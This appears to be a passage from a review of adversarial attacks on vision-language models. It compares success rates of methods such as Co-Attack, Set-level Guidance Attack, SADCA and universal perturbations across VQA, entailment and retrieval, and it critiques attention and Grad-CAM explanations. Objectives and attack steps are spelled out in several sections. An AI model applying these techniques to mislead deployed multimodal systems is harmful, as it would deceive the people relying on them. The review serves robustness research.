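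With the original image attack, VQA seemed much easier to attack than VSR, but with the added term and changes to both inputs, the attack on ViLT succeeded on 89 percent of VQA questions and 92 percent of VSR statements. Much of the apparent difference between the tasks may therefore have come from the original attack.

### Does size make a model more robust?

Guan and colleagues also report no clear relationship between robustness and model size, but their evidence is too limited to show that none exists. They tested four models on VQA and do not list their parameter counts. The models differ in much more than size. VisualBERT and LXMERT use an object detector to find regions in the image, while ViLT divides it into patches. VLE, which failed most often, received larger images and a higher image budget.

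Even an ideal comparison of four models would reveal little about whether robustness is related to size. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a ranking by robustness would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching the ranking by size through luck alone. The comparison could also easily miss a weak but real relationship.

Yin and colleagues concluded the opposite in the VQAttack paper, that larger models are more robust, because changes computed on VLMO-Large misled other models less often than changes computed on the smaller VLMO-Base. But that result shows how useful each model is as a surrogate for attacking other models, not how well it withstands an attack.

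Their results with VLMO-Base and VLMO-Large as targets are a much better test of the effect of size than comparing VisualBERT with VLE, because the two VLMO models share the same structure. When the researchers used each model's own public version as the surrogate to attack its fine-tuned version, they succeeded on 75.04 percent of VQA v2 questions for VLMO-Base and 61.60 percent for VLMO-Large. With TCL as the surrogate, the rates were 47.48 and 30.46 percent.

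The evidence still comes from only one pair of models, and some of the data look unreliable. For VLMO-Large on VQA v2, six of the seven attacks have the same success rates to two decimal places whether the surrogate is ViLT or ALBEF, which is probably a copying error. The larger VLMO model may well be harder to attack through a surrogate model, but these studies did not test whether it also withstands white-box attacks better.

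### The same attack in different studies

Several studies used Co-Attack as a baseline, which makes it possible to see how much a score depends on the setup. All three of the following results are for ViLT on VQA v2:

| Study | Access | Success rate of Co-Attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 2023 | Public version of the model | 35.13 |
| Yin and colleagues, 2024 | Public version of the model | 50.12 |
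| Guan and colleagues | Full access | 51.05 |

The first two results come from overlapping teams and similar setups but differ by 15 percentage points. The later study also used the stricter scoring rule, which should have lowered its result. So a difference of this size between two models in separate papers would not be evidence that one is more robust.

The benefit of coordination also varied. Guan and colleagues compared Co-Attack with a plain combination of PGD and BERT-Attack, and the plain combination did better on three of their four models. On ViLT, it reached 78.44 percent, compared with 51.05 percent for Co-Attack. This may be because Co-Attack targeted embeddings in this test while PGD targeted the answer directly, a difference that had a large effect on entailment. On LXMERT, the plain combination also beat the researchers' original method, by 94.34 to 80.20 percent, though elsewhere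 the paper gives 84.14 percent for what appears to be the same attack on LXMERT.

The studies agree on several points. Small image changes can mislead every model tested, whether it uses attention, separate modules or a list of answers. Perturbing the full image is usually more effective than changing one word. Attacks also work better the closer their target is to the model's output. Targeting the joint embedding works better than targeting the separate ones, and targeting the answer itself works better still. The ranking of models is much less certain, because the studies differ in their budgets, scoring rules and search quality.

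These findings are also becoming dated. The main studies tested models from 2016 to 2023, and even Ren and colleagues, writing in 2026, used ALBEF, a 2021 model, as the target of their entailment test. The results show how these designs could fail, but the percentages do not apply to current generative models.

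## What do Flickr30K and MSCOCO retrieval add?

Image-text retrieval is the only task that all the usual targets of these attacks can perform. The fused models ALBEF and TCL can also do visual entailment, but the aligned model CLIP cannot. Researchers therefore use retrieval to compare the two designs, or to test whether an attack computed on one also works on the other.

Retrieval tests on Flickr30K and MSCOCO usually cover ALBEF, TCL, and two versions of CLIP with different image encoders. TCL has the same structure as ALBEF but different training objectives. CLIP-ViT uses a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. CLIP-CNN uses a convolutional network, an older design that combines small neighboring areas step by step.

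### The collections and the score

Flickr30K and MSCOCO both contain photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with about five captions per photograph. MSCOCO is about four times as large, with 123,287 captioned photographs. The usual retrieval test uses 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions from Flickr30K, or 5,000 photographs and about 25,000 captions from MSCOCO.

Retrieval has two directions. Given a photograph, the model ranks all the test captions, and any of the photograph's five captions is correct. Given a caption, it ranks all the test photographs, and only one is correct. The invented ranking below shows the top five captions for a photograph of a brown dog catching a frisbee on a beach.

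| Rank | Caption | Written for this photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dog jumps on the sand | No |
| 2 | A brown dog catches a frisbee at the beach | Yes |
| 3 | Two children build a sandcastle | No |
| 4 | A dog leaps for a flying disc | Yes |
| 5 | A man throws a ball to his dog | No |

The best-placed correct caption is in second place, so this search fails by R@1 and succeeds by R@5. In general, let r be the rank of the best-placed correct result for a query. Then

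R@K = (number of queries with r ≤ K) / (number of queries).

If three other photographs have their first correct caption at ranks 1, 1 and 8, then R@1 for the four searches is 50 percent, R@5 is 75 percent and R@10 is 100 percent. An attack that moves a correct caption from first to third place counts as a success under R@1 but not under R@5.

The size of the collection also affects the result. Ren and colleagues used the method from *Set-level Guidance Attack* to compute changes on ALBEF, with an image budget of 2/255 and one changed word, then tested them on CLIP-ViT. The attack displaced 32.39 percent of the correct top captions on Flickr30K and 58.11 percent on MSCOCO. The MSCOCO test has five times as many captions competing for first place, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to displace the right one. The difference therefore does not show that CLIP is less robust on MSCOCO photographs.

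Papers abbreviate the two directions as TR and IR, but they don't all define them the same way. *Set-level Guidance Attack* uses TR for text retrieval, in which the model finds captions for a photograph, and IR for image retrieval, in which it finds photographs for a caption. Chen and colleagues reverse these, describing TR as text-to-image and IR as image-to-text. The mistake is probably only in their description, because their TR and IR figures for one older attack match, to two decimal places, those in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses TR for text retrieval.

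### When has an attack removed the match?

A photograph with five captions gives the model five chances to be right, so researchers have to decide whether an attack must succeed against all five. In the supplement to *Set-level Guidance Attack*, after Co-Attack altered Flickr30K photographs with full access to ALBEF, 89.60 percent no longer matched the caption used to compute the change, but only 80.60 percent matched none of their five captions.

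The other captions matter more when the attack moves to a new model. Co-Attack changes a photograph to push it away from one caption and does not use the other four. Of the photographs that matched none of their captions on ALBEF, 50.50 percent matched one of those four on TCL, as did 41 and 43 percent on the two versions of CLIP.

The supplement also argues that success on the surrogate makes success on the target much more likely. When an altered photograph no longer matched the chosen caption on ALBEF, it also failed to match that caption on TCL in 40.51 percent of cases, compared with an overall success rate of 15.21 percent. But the comparison is unfair because the first figure concerns one caption and the second all five, and losing one is much easier. If only the top-ranked caption counts as a match, at least four of the five captions fail even without an attack.

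Many captions also fit photographs they were not written for. In the invented ranking, "A dog jumps on the sand" describes the photograph well enough, but it counts as wrong because someone wrote it for a different picture. The neutral labels in SNLI-VE have a similar weakness. In both cases, the correct answer depends on how someone produced the text, and nobody originally checked every picture against every sentence.

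Two projects have looked for such missing matches in MSCOCO. *Crisscrossed Captions* (Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues, 2020) collected human similarity judgments for 267,095 pairs, each made up of two captions, two images, or an image and a caption, and found valid matches that the original dataset lacked. *ECCV Caption* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used five retrieval models to propose missing matches and had people check them. For the queries it covered, the number of correct captions per photograph rose from five to about 18, and the number of correct photographs per caption from one to about 8.5.

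R@1 therefore underestimates how often a model's first result fits, especially when it searches for photographs. Chun and colleagues also compared 25 models and found that the ranking changed when they used the extended matches and a score that accounts for all correct results. The R@K scores from the older tests had largely agreed with one another, but that agreement was not good evidence that they measured retrieval correctly.

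Because of missing matches, an attack that replaces the labeled caption with another accurate one counts as a success, although a person using the search would see nothing wrong. How often this happens is unknown, but comparing R@1 with R@10 gives a hint. When Ren and colleagues used Set-level Guidance Attack to transfer changes from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, 12.41 percent of the correct captions on Flickr30K lost first place, but only 1.30 percent dropped out of the top ten. Most of the affected photographs therefore still had a correct caption near the top, and the caption that ranked above it may often have been a close competitor.

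When the same method had full access to ALBEF, it removed 96.98 percent of the correct captions from first place and 91.90 percent from the top ten. Missing matches can explain little of that result, but they matter more when transfer attacks are weak or differences between methods are small.

### Why Set-level Guidance Attack uses several captions

Set-level Guidance Attack, from 2023, tries to prevent a photograph from escaping through its other captions. It works in three steps:

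1. It replaces one word in each of the five captions, choosing the word that makes the caption least similar to the original photograph.
2. It changes the photograph so that it moves away from all five altered captions at once.
3. It starts again from the original caption and replaces one word, this time to make the caption least similar to the altered photograph.

Write I and T for the surrogate's image and text encoders, i′ for the altered photograph, t′ₖ for the k-th altered caption, and s(i′) for the photograph resized by a factor s. The second step minimizes

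Σₖ Σₛ cos( T(t′ₖ), I(s(i′)) ),

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The sum includes five sizes, from half to one and a half times the original. A change that works at all of these sizes and against all five captions is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the surrogate. In the researchers' tests, using more than one caption increased transfer considerably, though the benefit leveled off as they added more.

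With pixel changes limited to 2/255 and one word changed, attacks built on ALBEF succeeded against TCL in caption retrieval 45.42 percent of the time, compared with 15.21 percent for Co-Attack. Against CLIP-ViT, the rate rose from 23.60 to 33.38 percent. But *Set-level Guidance Attack* also reports that changing one word and leaving the photograph untouched succeeded against CLIP-ViT 29.33 percent of the time. When the model searched for photographs instead, changing the word alone succeeded 43.17 percent of the time and the full method 44.16 percent. The method therefore adds very little when attacks transfer from a fused model to CLIP, although it adds a great deal between the two fused models.

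The word changes also succeeded more often on new models, whereas most transfer attacks are weaker on them. The researchers chose the words using ALBEF, where the changes succeeded 11.57 percent of the time, compared with 29.33 percent on CLIP-ViT and 32.69 percent on CLIP-CNN. If the changes exploited a weakness peculiar to ALBEF, they would probably have succeeded less often on CLIP. A simpler explanation is that they remove information any model would need, and that CLIP is less able to compensate for the loss.

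### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to make the computed changes more varied. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (Liu, Zhou and He, 2025) introduces LSSA, which shuffles the pieces of one part of the photograph while computing the change. Shuffling the whole photograph also improved transfer from ALBEF to TCL, but it reduced success on ALBEF by about five percentage points, which the researchers attribute to the loss of spatial information. Shuffling only one part preserved nearly all of it.

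HQA-VLAttack (2026) makes a photograph less similar to its own captions and more similar to those of other photographs. Liu, Xu and colleagues, who introduced it, reason that a search compares captions with one another, so the right one may still come first if a change makes the photograph less similar to every caption. SADCA, by Li and colleagues, works similarly, but it alternates five times between changing the words and changing the photograph, and also uses random crops, rotations and changes in brightness.

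SimVLA, from Ren and colleagues, uses the photograph to choose which word to replace and ignores the word least related to the picture when computing the image change. It also simplifies Set-level Guidance Attack by leaving out the third step. When attacks built on ALBEF were transferred to CLIP-ViT, removing that step from the older method raised the success rate from 32.39 to 35.71 percent, although the altered pairs became slightly more similar on ALBEF itself. Chen and colleagues also found that the second round of word changes did more harm than good. The two results suggest that the extra step fits the change too closely to the surrogate model.

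The table shows the percentage of Flickr30K cases in which attacks computed on ALBEF removed the correct captions from first place. All the methods could replace one word.

| Method | Image budget | ALBEF (full access) | TCL | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 2/255 | 97.24 | 45.42 | 33.38 | 34.93 |
| LSSA | 2/255 | 97.29 | 59.43 | 36.32 | 40.87 |
| SimVLA | 2/255 | 94.79 | 63.65 | 52.52 | 56.69 |
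| HQA-VLAttack | 2/255 | 99.79 | 73.02 | 52.15 | 59.64 |
| Set-level Guidance Attack, repeated for the SADCA study | 8/255 | 99.90 | 87.88 | 36.69 | 39.59 |
| SADCA | 8/255 | 100 | 98.52 | 81.10 | 85.44 |

With full access, attacks succeed close to 100 percent of the time at either budget, so this part of the test can no longer distinguish good attacks from better ones. It can still show that a model is not robust, and all the studies agree on that.

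Attacks transfer less well between different types of model. With an image budget of 2/255, HQA-VLAttack had a success rate of 74.07 percent from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN but only 25.13 percent from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF. A larger image budget does not necessarily close this gap. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 nearly doubled the success rate of Set-level Guidance Attack from ALBEF to TCL but added only about three percentage points from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT.

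SADCA shows that a better search can make attacks much more effective at 8/255. It reached 87.07 percent from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, though only 49.43 percent from CLIP-CNN to ALBEF. Its advantage over older methods is smaller than it appears in the table, because it used 50 steps to change the photograph and they used 10. When Li and colleagues gave an earlier method, SA-AET, 50 steps and additional image transformations, it reached 75.71 percent from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, compared with 81.10 percent for SADCA, and did slightly better than SADCA on TCL.

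Part of the gap between model types may come from resizing images. ALBEF and TCL take images of 384 by 384 pixels and CLIP takes 224 by 224, so researchers have to resize an altered photograph before trying it on the other type, which may blur the computed change.

Small differences between papers mean little even when the budgets match. Three papers repeated Set-level Guidance Attack at 8/255 from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, and their success rates for captions were 36.69, 39.14 and 42.94 percent. A new method that beats a published figure by five points may therefore be no better than the old one.

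The usual setup also lets the attacker alter both the photograph used as the query and the captions being searched, as in the definition used for HQA-VLAttack. Someone who uploads a photograph to a search service cannot change everyone else's captions, so the rates for changing both do not apply there. *Set-level Guidance Attack* includes results for changing only the photographs, with a simpler method and a budget of 2/255. When the photographs were altered using ALBEF, TCL lost 3.06 percent of the correct captions and CLIP-ViT lost 8.96 percent.

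### Do retrieval results predict entailment results?

Ren and colleagues tested this directly by trying images and sentences they had altered for retrieval on models fine-tuned for visual entailment or visual grounding.

The table compares the success rates, in percent, of attacks computed on CLIP-ViT and tested on ALBEF. The attacks may change each pixel by at most 2/255 and change one word of the text. DRA and SA-AET extend Set-level Guidance Attack. The retrieval columns report Flickr30K results at rank 1.

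| Method | Finding captions | Finding photographs | Entailment | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 12.41 | 27.46 | 32.97 | 54.92 |
| DRA | 13.24 | 29.42 | 32.70 | 55.12 |
| SA-AET | 13.87 | 30.14 | 33.17 | 55.04 |
| SimVLA | 22.00 | 42.40 | 38.97 | 56.93 |

The retrieval rate does not predict the level of the entailment rate. An attack that removes one correct caption in eight changes one entailment label in three. SimVLA is the strongest method on every task, but its lead over the older methods shrinks from at least 12 points in image retrieval to about six in entailment and two in grounding. The differences among the three older methods almost disappear. The results are similar on TCL and for attacks computed on CLIP-CNN.

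Some of the differences in attack success rates come from the scoring. For entailment and grounding, Ren and colleagues count any sufficiently changed prediction as a success, but for retrieval they count only correct matches that the attack removes. *Set-level Guidance Attack* measured grounding accuracy instead and reported that it fell only from 58.46 to 53.55 percent, even though the researchers had computed the image changes on ALBEF, the model they were testing. That test changed only the photographs, whereas Ren and colleagues also changed a word, which can change the correct answer. If "left" becomes "right" in a phrase, for example, the model should mark a different region.

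The word change may also account for much of the entailment result. The success rates measure the word and image changes together, and image changes computed on CLIP-ViT with PGD removed only 1.98 percent of ALBEF's correct captions. In the 2022 study by Zhang, Yi and Sang, changing one word with full access to ALBEF succeeded on about a third of the entailment pairs, if the columns of their table are in the likely order. The older methods also succeed on about a third here, so the experiment gives little evidence that their image changes had an effect, though it doesn't rule one out.

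Image captioning gives cleaner evidence that image changes carry over between tasks, because the model receives only the photograph. Researchers altered MSCOCO photographs using ALBEF and a retrieval objective, then had another model, BLIP, caption them. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely they match human-written ones, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

| Method | CIDEr at 2/255 | CIDEr at 8/255 |
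|---|---|---|
| No attack | 133.3 | 133.3 |
| Co-Attack | 125.5 | not reported |
| Set-level Guidance Attack | 116.0 | 91.4 |
| DRA | 115.9 | 88.3 |
| HQA-VLAttack | 104.6 | not reported |
| SADCA | not reported | 50.3 |

Here, too, large improvements in retrieval carried over, but small ones often did not. With perturbations limited to 2/255, DRA was about four points better than Set-level Guidance Attack at disrupting caption retrieval with attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, but the two were practically equal in captioning.

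Li and colleagues tested newer generative models on a task closer to entailment. They showed each model an altered Flickr30K photograph with an altered caption and asked whether the picture showed what the caption described, allowing only yes or no. They used ALBEF to generate the alterations, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 and the caption by at most one word. For the SADCA attack, they reported success rates of 78.61 percent on GPT-5, 86.34 percent on Qwen3-VL-8B and 40.34 percent on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

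The attack explains only part of these rates. For unaltered pairs, the table gives rates of 23.88 percent for GPT-5 and 14.4 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B, presumably the share to which the model answered "no". The changed word in the caption is again a problem, because "no" can be the right answer to an altered caption. The ranking of the methods also varied between tests. SA-AET beat Set-level Guidance Attack in every transfer test on retrieval at this budget and also on GPT-5, but it did worse on LLaVA, with 14.30 percent against 17.60 percent.

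So retrieval results can help select strong attacks for an entailment test, as long as the gap between the attacks is wide. They cannot replace that test, because a model may resist most attacks in retrieval and still have many of its entailment labels changed.

### One change for every photograph

All of these attacks compute a new change for each photograph. A universal perturbation is a single change, computed once, that can be added to any photograph. It is usually less effective because it cannot be tailored to the details of a particular picture, but applying it to a new photograph takes almost no computation.

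Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, describe a typical objective. Write xⱼ and yⱼ for the j-th image and caption in a training collection, and D for a measure of the difference between two embeddings. The attack then looks for one change δ within the budget that maximizes

Σⱼ [ D(I(xⱼ + δ), I(xⱼ)) + D(I(xⱼ + δ), T(yⱼ)) ].

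The first term moves each image away from its original embedding, and the second away from its caption. For text, the researchers hide the words of the training captions one at a time to find those that matter most, then insert these words into other sentences to see which one disturbs the meaning most. That word can replace a random word or the most important word of any new sentence.

The objective doesn't use questions or entailment labels, so a universal perturbation that also disrupts entailment would reveal a weakness the tasks share. The three researchers tested their perturbation on Flickr30K, MSCOCO and the grounding dataset RefCOCO+. For SNLI-VE, the evidence is the drop of nearly 20 percent reported in *One Perturbation is Enough*, but that attack also changed the hypotheses, so a result for the image change alone would be much more informative.

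### The same photographs in several tests

The tests share photographs as well as models. SNLI-VE uses photographs from Flickr30K, while VQA v2 and RefCOCO+ use photographs from MSCOCO. Ren and colleagues evaluated their attack on four datasets, but the photographs come from only two collections, both taken from Flickr.

A model's failure on SNLI-VE therefore does not independently confirm its failure on Flickr30K retrieval. Failing both does show that the weakness affects more than one task. But Flickr30K and MSCOCO both consist of everyday photographs, so these results don't show whether a model would be more or less vulnerable on other kinds of pictures, such as medical scans or diagrams.

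The models' training data also included some of this material. ALBEF's developers used MSCOCO in pretraining, and researchers usually fine-tune the fused models on the training split of the dataset they test. CLIP's training pairs came from the internet and may include copies of Flickr photographs. Training on the same or similar photographs probably raises accuracy when there is no attack, but it is unclear whether it makes a model more or less vulnerable to one. Shared training data could also help explain why attacks transfer so well from ALBEF to TCL, in which case their similar designs would matter less than they seem to.

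Mixing tasks creates another risk, which is that a model fine-tuned for retrieval may have trained on photographs that appear in the entailment test. SNLI-VE and the Flickr30K retrieval test each set aside 1,000 photographs, but not necessarily the same ones. Researchers who carry attacks from one task to the other need to compare the lists of photographs and remove any overlap between training and test sets.

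Because the tasks share photographs, a researcher could also alter a photograph within a fixed budget, leave the text unchanged, and test it on both retrieval and its entailment hypotheses. This would show whether the photographs that the model no longer matches to their captions are also the ones whose predicted entailment labels change. Averages from separate tests cannot show this overlap.

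## Do these tasks show why a model failed?

A wrong label in visual entailment, or a wrong answer to a clear question in VQA, is easy to check against the picture. A changed rank in retrieval is harder to interpret because it depends on the rest of the collection. Suppose an attack lowers the similarity between a photograph and its caption from 0.30 to 0.27. If the best competing caption scores 0.25, the right caption stays in first place. If the collection also contains a caption that scores 0.28, the right one drops to second, even though the attack had the same effect on the pair. Researchers could report the similarity itself, but a person looking at the picture cannot judge whether 0.27 is right.

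Visual entailment and VQA make it easier to see that a model failed, but a wrong label does not show which part of the model went wrong. Researchers have looked for the cause using attention maps, gradient-based maps, and written explanations.

### What an attention map shows

Xie and colleagues called their 2019 model Explainable Visual Entailment (EVE) because it can display which parts of a photograph it weights most for a given hypothesis. One version, EVE-Image, represents the photograph as a grid, with a vector qⱼ for each position j. It compares each of these with a vector r that represents the text:

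aⱼ = softmax( r · qⱼ / √d ),

where d is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model adds up the image vectors in these proportions and combines the result with the text to predict a label. An attention map displays the weights as brighter and darker areas over the photograph.

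For "A human playing guitar", the attention map is brightest around the guitar, and the model correctly predicts entailment. For "Two children are swimming in the ocean", a second version of the model gives the most weight to the children and the sand, and predicts contradiction. Xie and colleagues write that the attention leads to these labels. That is plausible, but these are two chosen examples, and they did not measure how often the maps highlight the right object. A map also shows only where the weight lies, so the second one does not explain why children on sand led to "contradiction" and not "neutral".

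Even the guitar map may be misleading. EVE mixes information between the positions of the grid before it compares the photograph with the hypothesis, so the vector at the guitar's position also carries information from elsewhere in the photograph. The hypothesis also affects the prediction directly, and the hypothesis-only network did nearly as well as EVE-Image. The model could therefore give the guitar a high weight and still base its answer mostly on the hypothesis.

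### Using gradients to find what supports an answer

An attention weight measures how much a model takes from a region, whatever effect this has on the answer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that instead looks for the regions that raise the score of one particular answer. They designed it for convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces many coarse grids Aₖ. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature appears at each position. If y is the score of the chosen answer, then

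αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions,

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).

The weight αₖ estimates how much the answer's score would rise if feature k became slightly stronger. The method multiplies each feature's grid by its weight, adds the results, and discards negative values, which count against the answer. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 positions in two of the networks the researchers used.

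Because the calculation starts from a chosen answer, the same picture and question can produce several maps. For example, for the question "What color is the firehydrant?", the map for "red" highlights the red lower part of the hydrant, the map for "yellow" highlights its yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covers all of it. The method can therefore produce a sensible map for an answer the model did not give, and such a map can show what in the picture gave a wrong answer some support.

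Transformers, the type of network behind ALBEF and most later models, have many layers of attention, each with several sets of weights called heads. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine attention with gradients. For each layer with attention weights A, they compute

Ā = the average over all heads of max(0, A × ∂y/∂A),

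where × multiplies matching entries. Suppose that one region has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.10, so the region with less attention is more relevant to the answer. A region whose gradient is negative gets zero.

The method then tracks relevance through the network in a table R, which starts with each word or image region relevant only to itself. At each self-attention layer, the method replaces R with R + ĀR. After the last layer, one row of R gives the relevance of every word and region to the embedding the model uses to predict its answer. Models that process image and text in separate streams need further rules for the layers that connect the two.

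Chefer and colleagues consider attention maps alone inadequate as explanations, because a map of one layer leaves out the other layers and the rest of the network. Averaging the heads equally also distorts the result, since some heads matter much more than others. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, claim that the attention map makes their model explainable, and much of this disagreement can be tested.

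### Testing the maps

If a map identifies the regions that matter, removing those regions should quickly make the model less accurate, and removing the others should do little harm. Chefer and colleagues tested this on 10,000 randomly chosen VQA questions with VisualBERT and LXMERT. When they removed LXMERT's image regions from least to most relevant, accuracy held up well even after they had removed more than 80 percent of them. When they started with the most relevant regions, accuracy dropped steeply. Ranking the regions by raw attention worked much worse.

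Accuracy never fell to zero, even with every image region removed, because the models could still answer some questions from the text. This language prior makes any set of regions seem less necessary than it is, but it affects all the methods alike, so the comparison between them is still valid.

The researchers also tested an image classifier, ViT, and reported the results as the area under the accuracy curve. A good method scores high when the least relevant parts are removed first and low when the most relevant parts are removed first.

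| Method | Least relevant first | Most relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, adapted to the last attention layer | 41.52 | 34.06 |
| Raw attention in the last layer | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Attention combined across layers, without gradients | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| Attention times gradient, across layers | 54.61 | 17.32 |

Raw attention is the weaker guide, though it is not useless. Surprisingly, it beat Grad-CAM on both tests. This is a reason for caution when researchers apply Grad-CAM to transformers, where the outcome may depend on which layer they choose. It does not show that Grad-CAM works poorly on the convolutional networks it was made for.

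Selvaraju and colleagues ran a similar check on a convolutional classifier. They covered patches of 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with their Grad-CAM maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means that both ranked the patches in the same order and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. The three older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220. They correctly conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than these alternatives, but 0.254 is still a weak correlation.

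People can also find the maps hard to read. In another experiment, 43 crowdworkers saw maps made from photographs containing two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map was for. With a sharper version of Grad-CAM, they were right 61.23 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

### Do models look where people look?

*Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) compared the attention maps of VQA models of the time with maps collected from people. Participants were shown blurred photographs with questions and could sharpen whichever regions they needed to find the answer. The models' attention maps did not seem to cover the same regions.

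Selvaraju and colleagues compared these human maps with Grad-CAM maps for a VQA model that had no attention mechanism. The rank correlation was 0.136 over 1,374 question-image pairs. They describe the model as surprisingly good at locating the relevant regions, since nobody had trained it to do so and random maps would score zero. That description is fair, but the correlation is so small that the human map is little help in predicting the model's.

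Comparing a model's map with a human one cannot show whether the model's map is faithful, that is, whether it reflects what the model used. If a model answers "yellow" to every question about bananas without using the picture, a map centered on the banana would match the human map but be unfaithful. Conversely, a map that looks odd to people may accurately reflect what the model used.

Selvaraju and colleagues give an example of this second kind. They trained a classifier on 250 images of doctors and 250 of nurses from a search engine, and it told the two apart with 82 percent accuracy on new images. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the model relied on gender. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same,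 accuracy rose to 90 percent.

This is stronger evidence than a map alone, because the researchers used the map to form a hypothesis and then tested it by rebalancing the training images. But the improvement shows only that the imbalance was harmful, and counting the men and women in those images would have suggested the same remedy.

### Heat maps under attack

Maps made during attacks are harder to interpret. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until a classifier labeled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the right animals. The researchers take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the animals.

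The same result is discouraging for someone trying to explain the failure, because these maps looked normal even though the model was completely wrong. A heat map usually shows how the support for an answer is spread over the picture, not how strong that support is, so an answer the model scores very low can still have a convincing map. The map for "airliner" would be more relevant to the mistake, but the researchers did not show it.

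The heat maps that Zhang and colleagues published with Co-Attack are for visual grounding, not entailment. In their illustration, changing only the image or only the text hardly moved the heat map. Changing both without coordination moved it slightly, but much of it stayed on the described object. Only Co-Attack, which coordinates the two changes, moved it away from the object.

This illustration is consistent with the idea that coordinated changes reinforce each other, but it doesn't measure how often they do. In this task, ALBEF uses a map derived from Grad-CAM to choose among candidate regions, so the map is also part of the prediction. When the map moves off the object, that movement is the failure, and its cause is still unknown.

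The weaker attacks seldom succeeded on this task, so it is also unsurprising that they left the map in place. On the validation set of the grounding dataset RefCOCO+, changing the image alone succeeded 15.97 percent of the time, and changing both inputs separately succeeded 19.21 percent of the time, if the columns of the source table are in their likely order. On visual entailment, the same image attack on ALBEF succeeded about 42 percent of the time, so maps for those pairs would be more informative. If they still centered on the guitar after the label had changed, they would not help explain the error.

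The relevance maps that Guan and colleagues show for VQA change under attack. In one example, relevance shifts from a car's doors to other parts of the car. But their attack works by weakening the regions with high relevance scores, so it directly targets the scores that the map displays. The example shows that an attacker can manipulate such maps, but it is not independent evidence that the answer changed because the model stopped using the doors. The attack also replaces words in the question, and answering the changed question may require a different part of the picture.

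They also show maps for spatial reasoning, where the attack made ViLT misjudge whether a cellphone was to the left or right of a keyboard. They conclude that the model failed to capture the objects and their orientation. The maps can support the claim about the objects but not the one about orientation, because a bright patch on each object would look the same whichever side the model placed the phone on.

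None of these experiments tested whether a map could be changed without changing the answer. Such a change would be more worrying for anyone who relies on maps to check a model, because a correct answer gives no reason to suspect that the map is false. The airliner example is close to the opposite case, in which the answer changes but the map for the true object does not.

### Written explanations

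A sentence can express things that a heat map cannot, such as left and right or why a label is neutral. Researchers collected human explanations to train and test models that write their own. *Attentive Explanations* (2017) reports that, for VQA-X, people saw an image, a question and its answer, and wrote what should follow the word "because". They wrote one explanation for each training item and five for each validation or test item, and marked the visual evidence in the image.

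The explanations in e-SNLI-VE mostly come from a text-only dataset, whose writers saw a caption instead of the photograph. When Kayser and colleagues first combined these explanations with the photographs, they judged 36 percent to be of low quality. The filters and new annotations described earlier improved the explanations, and in a later check, people found that 83 percent justified the label at least weakly, compared with 91 percent for VQA-X.

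*e-ViL*, a benchmark by the same researchers, compares four models on these two datasets and a third about film scenes. Human judges first do the task themselves, then rate whether the explanation justifies the answer. Their ratings count only if they got the task right. "Yes" scores 1, "weak yes" 2/3, "weak no" 1/3, and "no" 0. Three people rate each explanation, and each model is rated on 300 items per dataset.

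The explanation score is the average of these ratings, multiplied by 100 in the table below. The overall score is the explanation score multiplied by the model's accuracy on the task. For example, the model e-UG scored 68.9 for its explanations on e-SNLI-VE and was 79.5 percent accurate, so its overall score was 54.8. The last column gives the share of explanations across all three datasets that judges marked as untrue to the image.

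| Explanations from | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X | Untrue to the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 59.6 | 65.4 | 25.0 |
| FME | 58.5 | 63.2 | 21.8 |
| RVT | 59.4 | 67.1 | 20.4 |
| e-UG | 68.9 | 71.5 | 15.9 |
| People | 76.2 | 84.5 | not reported |

The benchmark rates only explanations of correct answers, so these scores don't measure explanations of failures. Kayser and colleagues assume for simplicity that an explanation is always false when the answer is wrong. If someone ran the benchmark during an attack, the explanation score would cover only the answers that remained correct.

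The ratings also measure whether an explanation is convincing, not whether it is faithful. RVT receives only a list of the objects in the picture, and its explanations rated about as well as those of PJ-X and FME on e-SNLI-VE and better on VQA-X. Its language model can write a convincing sentence without much visual information. Some of the human explanations are also easy to guess without the picture, such as "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" when the answer to "What is the woman in the image doing?" is "surfing".

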